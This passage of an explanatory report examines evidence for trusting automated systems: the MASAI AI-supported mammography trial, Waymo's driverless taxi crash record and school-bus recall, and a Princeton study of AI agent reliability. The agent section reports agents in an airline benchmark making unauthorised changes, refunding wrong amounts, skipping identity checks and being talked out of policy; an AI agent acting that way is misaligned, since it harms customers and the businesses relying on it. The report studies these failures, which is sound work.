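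The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Readers saw the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the marks. They were also told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the readers. Radiologists misled by planted wrong suggestions had shown how harmful such influence can be, but here the researchers hoped to use it. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew that the risk was high. This depends on the scores being accurate. The following figures come from the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

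| Risk score | Women | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour would need about 100 hours to find one cancer among the women with scores of 1 to 7. But the radiologists knew these scores, so they may have missed some cancers because they did not expect any. Those cancers could be found only later, which is another reason to count interval cancers.

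### Less reading and more cancers detected

The researchers published the results in stages, starting in 2023 with a safety check on about 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group, although chance could still explain the difference. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Lång and colleagues estimated that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time.

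The second report, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), covered detection in the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reported the interval cancers. The table gives the final counts. The interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

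| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. It also led to 83 more recalls, but only seven more false positives.

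### Non-inferiority and the 12% reduction

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the work AI would save. They estimated that enrolling 100,000 women would give at least an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase if AI made no difference.

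Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.92) and 1.76 without it (1.42 to 2.15). The counts in the table are enough to reproduce their comparison, using a standard approximation:

- ratio of the two rates: (82 ÷ 53,043) ÷ (93 ÷ 52,872) = 0.88
- margin of error on a logarithmic scale: 1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.297
- 95% confidence interval: 0.88 × e^(−0.297) to 0.88 × e^(0.297), or 0.65 to 1.18

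The upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, so AI met the test of non-inferiority. But it is above 1, so the trial did not show a statistically significant reduction in interval cancers. The widely reported 12% reduction is the best single estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in about 41% of such trials.

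Many reports left this out. The press release that ecancer reproduces said that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) put the figure in its headline. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval*, wrote of "significant decreases". But an expert panel called the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The release also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 versus 59). The same formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.49 to 1.08 for that ratio, so this difference could also be due to chance. For a ratio of 0.88 to be statistically significant, the trial would have needed more than five times as many women.

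AI narrowly passed the non-inferiority test, and would have failed if the margin had been 15% instead of 20%. A 20% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Because the women would bear this risk while the clinic saved work, they have a strong claim to a say in setting the margin. Still, radiologists did little more than half the usual reading with no sign that they missed more cancers, which is much better evidence than institutions had for most systems in this report when they adopted them.

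With interval cancers counted as misses, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (95% confidence interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups (98.4% to 98.6%). The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the extra cancers detected. With 93 interval cancers instead of 82, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%. Any benefit to women from the higher sensitivity therefore depends on whether those extra cancers needed treatment.

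### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the patient. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group than in the other group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. That leaves 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number. Chance may explain some of these. The rest are either cancers that would have been found later without AI or cases of overdiagnosis.

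Nobody can tell by looking at a single tumour whether it would ever have caused harm. In *The estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening vary between 0% and over 50%*, Chaltiel and Hill (2021) found no agreement on how common overdiagnosis is, even in ordinary screening.

The types of cancer found give some reassurance. Hernström and colleagues reported three low-grade in situ cancers in each group. These cancers are confined to where they began and are among the least likely to become dangerous. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and six without it. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, and some of those may have been harmless. The European panel thought the extra cancers suggested a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, which is plausible but unproven.

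The next round of screening should help answer the question. If AI mainly finds dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI group next time than in the control group. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that her team plans to study this.

### What the trial gives grounds to rely on

MASAI supports using version 1.7.0 of Transpara with the same division of work, in a screening programme like the one in southern Sweden. All the mammograms came from one make of machine, and 16 radiologists at a single centre read them. Fourteen of the radiologists had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. A clinic with less experienced radiologists would have weaker grounds for letting one of them read a mammogram alone.

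The MASAI trial does not support removing the radiologist. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the readers recalled only 39% of the women the AI placed in the riskiest 1%. A modelling study, *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme*, however, concludes that replacing both readers with AI would probably be the most cost-effective choice.

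The interim figures show what might have happened if the program had decided alone. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have produced about 2,670 false positives, compared with the 617 that actually occurred, and missed 36 of the 244 cancers. Recalling only the riskiest 1% would have cut the false positives to about 350 but missed 108 of the cancers. (A few of these apparent false positives may have been cancers that the readers missed.)

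A good result for Transpara also doesn't carry over to its competitors. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, estimates an average AUC of about 0.89 for such programs working alone. It estimates that a program's AUC in a new setting could be from 0.73 to 0.96, and therefore recommends testing a program on local data before using it.

The trial also provides no evidence that AI reduces deaths from breast cancer. Lång explains in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute because mortality takes so long to evaluate. MASAI did not establish a fall in interval cancers, so any claim about lives saved would be premature.

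Even here, many Swedish regions had started to introduce AI-supported screening before the main result came out, according to Lång in Lund University's announcement of the final results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*. They had evidence from the safety check and the higher detection rate, but did not yet know whether more women would develop cancer after a clear result.

### Whether radiologists lose their skill

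Radiologists who read mammograms with AI every day may become worse at reading them without it. A similar loss of skill may have occurred in the colonoscopy study that Sánchez describes. Lång and colleagues also warn that evidence of AI's safety could lead people to rely on it too much over time.

MASAI was not designed to measure loss of skill and could have hidden it. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so the same radiologists regularly read without AI. This probably helped them keep their skills. But if they did get worse at reading without AI, the control group's results would have been worse, making AI look better by comparison.

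With AI, the detection rate rose from 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the interim results to 7.2 among women who joined later, a figure found by subtracting the interim results from the final ones. Without AI, the rate fell from 5.1 to 4.6. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the program and came to trust it more. The fall in the control group could also mean that radiologists became worse at reading mammograms without AI, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

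Radiologists need to be able to read mammograms unaided even if AI is always available. The program gave no score for 368 mammograms in the trial, and radiologists had to read those without it. They also need this skill to reject the program's false alarms. After adopting AI, a clinic could still choose some sessions at random for radiologists to read without it. This would use up some of the time AI saves, but it would keep radiologists in practice and show whether their unaided detection was falling.

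### Trials and software updates

Nearly five years passed between the first woman's screening and the main result. Suppliers update their programs far more often, so by the time a trial ends, its result may apply to a version clinics no longer use. Critics can fairly argue that requiring a trial for every update would keep better software from patients or stop suppliers from improving it.

A trial can produce useful evidence before it ends. MASAI had a safety result in 2023, and half of the women got AI-supported screening while the trial was running. Some of what it tested, such as having one radiologist read most mammograms with the AI's score in view, also stays the same when the software changes. Lång and colleagues expect differences between programs to matter less than differences between radiologists.

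They also plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the AI on them. A new version should give high scores to the mammograms of women who turned out to have cancer, including those with interval cancers. If it gave many of them low scores, a clinic would have good reason to keep the old version. Testing a version this way takes far less time than another trial, but it cannot show how radiologists will respond to the new scores. If the new version marks a spot that nobody investigated at the time, researchers may not be able to tell whether the spot is a false alarm or a cancer that everyone missed.

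Tests on stored images can also miss problems that appear in use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers first ran a Google program on 115,973 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. They then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to change the program's thresholds.

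A sensible compromise would be to test small updates on stored images and then monitor recall and detection rates once the updates are in use. A new trial would be necessary when the program takes over more of the decision, for example if nobody would read mammograms with low scores. Screening programmes could also randomly assign women to the old or new version, since MASAI's archive randomised women automatically and few objected. Ruling out even a 20% increase in interval cancers would still take years and about 100,000 women.

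No second randomised trial has yet confirmed MASAI's results. The European panel cites non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, and *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload* (Pickover, 2026) reports a British study that found a possible increase of 10.4%. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another randomised trial, but it used AI to choose which women with clear mammograms to offer an MRI scan.

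England started a much larger trial in November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

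## Driverless taxis and the miles needed to show safety

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities. Researchers have a harder time judging the safety of these taxis by counting outcomes than they did in the Swedish screening trial, because fatal crashes are so rare. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A company could run taxis for years without learning from deaths alone whether its cars are safer than human drivers.

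### How many miles without a death are enough

Suppose a car has the same small chance *F* of a fatal crash in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*nF*). This chance is about 5% when *nF* is 3, so a car with a fatal crash rate of 3/*n* or higher would drive *n* miles without one at most 5% of the time. If a car drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, 3/*n* is therefore a 95% upper bound on its rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

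After 1 million miles without a death, the bound is 3 deaths per million miles, about 275 times the human rate. The car would need about 275 million miles without a death to bring the bound down to the human rate. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

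One death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate a rate close to the human one to within 20%, researchers would have to observe 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock's method also implies that it would take about 5 billion miles to show that a car causes 20% fewer deaths than people do.

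Injuries are much easier to study. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car is no worse than human drivers on this measure. The 100 cars could drive that far in about nine weeks.

### The same limit for software in general

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, had already made a similar argument about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The strictest target they considered allowed one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, engineers would have to run software for 3 billion hours without a failure to show that it met this target, which would take one computer about 340,000 years.

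A common way around this was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could show by experiment that the failures were independent enough, because that would take as much testing as measuring the reliability directly.

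In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini distinguished between building dependable software and demonstrating that it is dependable. They thought the requirements for critical software often exceeded what engineers could achieve, and even more often exceeded what they could demonstrate.

Aviation regulators therefore also want evidence about how developers designed and checked the software. Their main software standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that the methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Developers must instead trace each requirement through to the code and the tests. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change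 the outcome by itself. If a warning sounds when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is low, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the gear up, and one with only the aircraft low.

Such evidence affects how much a clean record should reassure anyone, even though it can't be turned into a failure rate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, a researcher points out that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand. Suppose a car's death rate is either 0.5 or 2 per 100 million miles, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one an 18% chance. An engineer whose design evidence had already reduced that chance to 10% should now put it at about 2%.

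Waymo calls its version of design evidence a safety case, and it tests each new release against set criteria. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The aviation method is harder to apply to driverless cars because much of their behaviour comes from training on data, not from code that an inspector can trace to a requirement.

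### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its driverless taxis with human drivers. By June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. It counts every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of fault.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
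| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The counts are calculated from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, which makes little difference because people have driven so many more miles than Waymo's cars.

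Waymo's staff did this analysis, but they used crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The method has also passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that this study found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. It also cites an earlier paper by Kusano's team that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, so the result has changed little as the mileage has grown.

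The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published a more independent test in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and kept 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymos. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers (roughly 59% to 75%, calculated as in the table) and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

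Insurance claims are a third source of evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

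These results are enough to show that Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the streets they use, but not to settle the question of deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's taxis had caused none, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles required. Waymo does not publish deaths separately, so anywhere from none to all three of the crashes in the last row of the table could have been fatal, which gives a rate between 0 and 1.1 per 100 million miles. Waymo also leaves a crash out of that row until it has obtained the police report, so the true number may be higher.

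### Whether the comparison with people is fair

Waymo's benchmark includes everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for a city that wants to know what happens when driverless taxis replace average driving. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, experienced taxi driver would want a comparison with drivers like that one, but no public data list taxi drivers' crashes and mileage separately.

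Death rates also depend on the roads. The published comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its taxis drive, but not for the time of day. Without such adjustments, a benchmark can be badly wrong. NHTSA found that the death rate on rural local roads in 2013 was 6.6 times the rate on urban interstates, so the national figure of 1.09 is only a rough guide for a city taxi. If human drivers on Waymo's streets have half the national death rate, a company would need about 550 million miles without a death to show that its taxis are as safe.

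People also fail to report many of their crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police and raises the human benchmark to match. That figure comes from national data and may not hold in every city. Even without the correction, Waymo would have about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

The opposite mistake can make the taxis look more dangerous than they are. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who compares Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes will therefore make the taxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

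Waymo's record also reflects the work of remote assistants. When a car encounters something it can't classify, it can send a question to an assistant, who answers while the car does the driving. Crashes that follow a wrong answer count against Waymo, so this help doesn't bias the comparison. But because the record covers the software and the assistants together, it isn't evidence that the software can be relied on with fewer or worse assistants.

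### Taxis that passed stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it near children who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation in October. By then Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) concluded from this mileage and the agency's contact with the company that similar incidents had likely happened before.

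NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep the taxi from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a taxi waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The fault affected all 3,067 vehicles with driverless software. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

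Because nobody was hit, none of these incidents appears in the crash figures. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, during which the taxis drove roughly 17 million miles, at two million a week. Even a collision or two would hardly have changed an average based on more than 100 million miles. The miles driven before August provided no evidence about the fault, because the earlier software did not behave this way.

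Waymo updated its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November and said the taxis were now better than human drivers around school buses. But *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that the Austin school district had recorded five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the updates. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the district had counted 23 by late January.

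One of the later incidents had a different cause, a remote assistant's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin stopped correctly and asked an assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

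Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, which lends some support to Waymo's claim that people are worse. However, testing the claim requires comparing how often Waymo's taxis and human drivers fail to stop per encounter with a school bus. Waymo has said its taxis meet school buses thousands of times a week, but nobody has published either rate for Austin. The cameras on the buses could help supply both.

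In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March.

### Faults that a whole fleet shares

A fault in Waymo's software is in every taxi at once, whereas a human driver who doesn't know the school bus rule is a danger only where that person drives. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the loss of traffic lights during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 caused Waymo's taxis to freeze and block other cars. In 2026 the company issued recalls because its software might let taxis drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA, or enter closed freeway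 construction zones.

Shared faults also weaken the rule of three, which treats each mile as a separate chance of disaster. Suppose two fleets each cause one death per 100 million miles in the long run. In the first, the deaths happen one at a time. In the second, a rare event such as a failed map update kills 100 people at once every 10 billion miles. The first fleet has a 6% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, while the second has a 97% chance. Driving that far without a death would therefore be almost no evidence against the second kind of risk, though it would be good evidence against the first.

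A shared fleet also has the advantage of fast updates. Waymo installed its school bus update on every affected taxi in under two weeks, and nobody could retrain 3,000 human drivers that quickly. But incidents followed the update, which shows that installing a change across a fleet is easier than knowing that it works.

Frequent updates make old miles weaker evidence of how safe the current software is, just as they can leave a screening trial out of date. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would need around 16 months to drive 275 million miles on a single release. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which is common in research on car safety. The pooled miles are a reasonable basis for estimating the taxis' effect so far, but a weaker basis for trusting next month's release.

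### Deploying early or waiting

Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly better than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. In a hypothetical city with 1,000 serious crashes a year, cars that are 10% better would prevent 100 of them a year if they took over all the driving now, so waiting five years for excellent cars would mean 500 more serious crashes. Companies also improve their cars by driving them, so a long wait might not produce the excellent ones.

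The case for early release is weakest where it relies on knowing that a car is 10% better. If the car is actually 10% worse, early release adds 500 serious crashes instead of preventing them. Kalra and Paddock's method implies that showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take more than 20 billion miles, while showing a 20% reduction in injuries would take only about 70 million. Supporters of early release therefore have to assume that cars which injure fewer people also kill fewer. That is likely for ordinary collisions, and Waymo's low number of serious crashes supports it, but it could be wrong for a rare fault that the whole fleet shares.

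People who want to wait can add that pedestrians and schoolchildren never agreed to take part in the experiment. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo said that its taxi braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This comparison starts when the child appeared, so it leaves out whether a careful driver who saw children and a crossing guard would have been going 17 miles an hour. NHTSA is investigating how the taxis are meant to behave near schools.

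Waymo's reduction in injuries is so large that a general ban would be hard to justify on the present evidence. But narrower restrictions are possible while a problem is being fixed. The Austin district asked Waymo only to keep its taxis off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and it was still asking in January. After the recall over construction zones, Waymo itself restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy. A similar pause around schools would have suspended service for a few hours a day.

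A company that starts with a small fleet can also detect a large difference in injuries before exposing many people to its taxis. Over 5 million miles, average drivers in Waymo's cities would have about 19 injury crashes, and taxis as safe as Waymo's would have three or four. Waymo roughly took this approach. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, years before it had enough miles for a published comparison, but expanded as the evidence grew.

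Regulators can't check whether other companies are doing the same, because companies must report crashes but not miles. IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for any other company. Requiring every company to report its miles for each software release would let regulators calculate these rates and help them notice when a new release did worse than the last.

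None of this evidence applies to the driver assistance in ordinary cars, such as Ford's BlueCruise. These systems steer and brake, but the driver has to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. IIHS warns that supervising them is monotonous, which wears down attention, and that many drivers trust them too much. A fair test has to cover the driver and the system together over months of use, as with people who check automated advice.

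## AI agents that succeed on average but not every time

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a booking system. The model reads a request, uses a tool, reads the result and continues until it completes or abandons the task. In the housing office, a chatbot could draft a refusal letter, but an agent could open the application, look up the payslips, record the decision and send the letter. If the agent made a mistake, the applicant might find out before anyone at the office did.

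Developers usually report an agent's performance as the share of test tasks it completes, often from a single attempt at each. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this average leaves out much of what people need to know before relying on an agent. Two of the Princeton researchers behind the paper, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also helped write the critique of predicting individuals' futures that covers COMPAS.

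### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the housing office tries two agents. Agent A has a 90% chance of succeeding on each application. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of applications and always fails on the other 10%. Both would score about 90% on a test that runs each application once.

The difference appears when the office repeats a task. If it picks an application at random and runs it eight times, agent A has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding every time. Agent B has a 90% chance, because it succeeds on all eight attempts at any application it can handle. Researchers call the chance that all *k* attempts succeed "pass^k". Another measure, "pass@k", counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and it ranks agent A higher.

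| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight attempts (pass@8) | over 99.9% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Pass@k suits a mathematician who needs one valid proof and can recognise it, but an office that handles the same kind of application every week is better served by pass^k.

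The last row shows outcome consistency, the Princeton group's own measure. It is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on each task. For agent A, *p* is always 0.9, which gives 0.8², or 0.64. For agent B, *p* is either 1 or 0, and both give 1. An agent that succeeded half the time on each task would score 0.

Agent B makes as many mistakes as agent A, and each has a 43% chance of getting eight different, randomly chosen applications all right. The office can rely on B only after finding out where it fails. If all its failures involve self-employed applicants, the office can send those applications to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest without error. No such rule would help with agent A, which may fail on any application. A short trial could also mislead the office about A, since it has a 59% chance of getting the same application right five times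 in a row.

A is easier to fix in one respect. If its errors are independent, the office can run it three times on each application and take the majority answer, which will be right 97% of the time. This wouldn't help with B, which would give the same wrong answer all three times. Repetition works for a yes-or-no question, but not when each run also acts on its answer, such as by sending a letter, because the letters will have gone out before the answers can be compared. Real agents fall somewhere between A and B, and it takes repeated runs to find out where.

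### How the Princeton group tested 15 models

Rabanser's team took four dimensions of reliability from engineering standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other dangerous machinery. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. That definition is hard to apply to an agent, because nobody can list all the web pages and requests it will meet, and it may reach the right result by an unsafe route. The group therefore offers twelve practical measures, of which these are the main ones:

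| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same result | Average of (2*p* − 1)² |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives changed conditions | Success under changed conditions ÷ normal success, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence indicates success | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
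| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which the agent talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings.

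Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26. Removing the faulty tasks made the agents' confidence look much more accurate, because an agent that is confident and correct counts as overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

Each agent attempted each task five times. Where they could, the researchers turned off the setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the hardware. They also reworded each request in five ways, changed the format of the data and made tools fail 20% of the time. After each task, the agent rated its confidence, and another language model checked for rule violations.

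The overall reliability score, which leaves out safety, improved only a little over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models became much more accurate. The single score does not show the large differences between the dimensions.

### Consistency and robustness

Outcome consistency remained low across all the models. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. In the paper's example, an airline agent approves a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, with the same customer, question and policy. If the refund is due, the agent's success rate on that request is 60%, which gives a consistency score of 0.04, close to that of a coin toss.

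Testing agents with five attempts makes them look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but it can't succeed two and a half times in five attempts, and it will score 0.2 on average. More attempts would reduce this error but cost more.

Agents also tended to use the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Their use of computing resources varied too, especially on GAIA, so a company could not easily budget for it.

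Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts. Smaller models may also score well because they fail the same tasks every time. The formula counts that as perfect consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

The group acknowledges that consistency is not always desirable. Someone using an agent to think of names for a shop, for example, wants different suggestions each time.

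Most agents coped well with failed tools and reformatted data. They had more trouble when a user reworded a request, the change an office will meet most often. If an agent completes 80% of tasks with the original wording and 60% with a paraphrase, its robustness to wording is 60 divided by 80, or 0.75. The newest models generally did modestly better on this measure, but many still lost accuracy. The tests covered only some of the changes agents meet in use, so the good results with failed tools may not carry over to every fault.

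### Confidence and broken rules

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. But a well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence on each of 100 tasks and succeeds at 70 of them. Its calibration is perfect, but an office could not use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

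A second agent also completes 70 tasks, but reports 95% confidence on those and 30% confidence on the 30 it fails. Its calibration is worse, since the real success rates are 100% and 0%, but it is much more useful because a clerk could check the 30 doubtful answers and find every error. The formula in the table, known as the Brier score, rates the second agent higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.79 for the first.

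Discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. For an office that wants to send only doubtful cases to a clerk, discrimination matters more than the gain in calibration.

The newest models also broke far fewer rules. On τ-bench, the researchers checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of following the airline's policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model, and most violations were low or moderate in severity.

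Averages can be especially misleading about safety. The group gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99 on safety, the same as one that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks. For this reason, the researchers keep safety out of the overall score and also report how often violations occur and how severe they are. But 26 tasks with five attempts each make only 130 runs, so an agent could complete them all without a violation and still cause a disaster on rare occasions.

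The study has other limits. It used one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and a different set might change an agent's results. The language model that looked for violations makes mistakes. Turning off random word choice may have made agents look more consistent than they would be with the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Whether more capability would solve the problem

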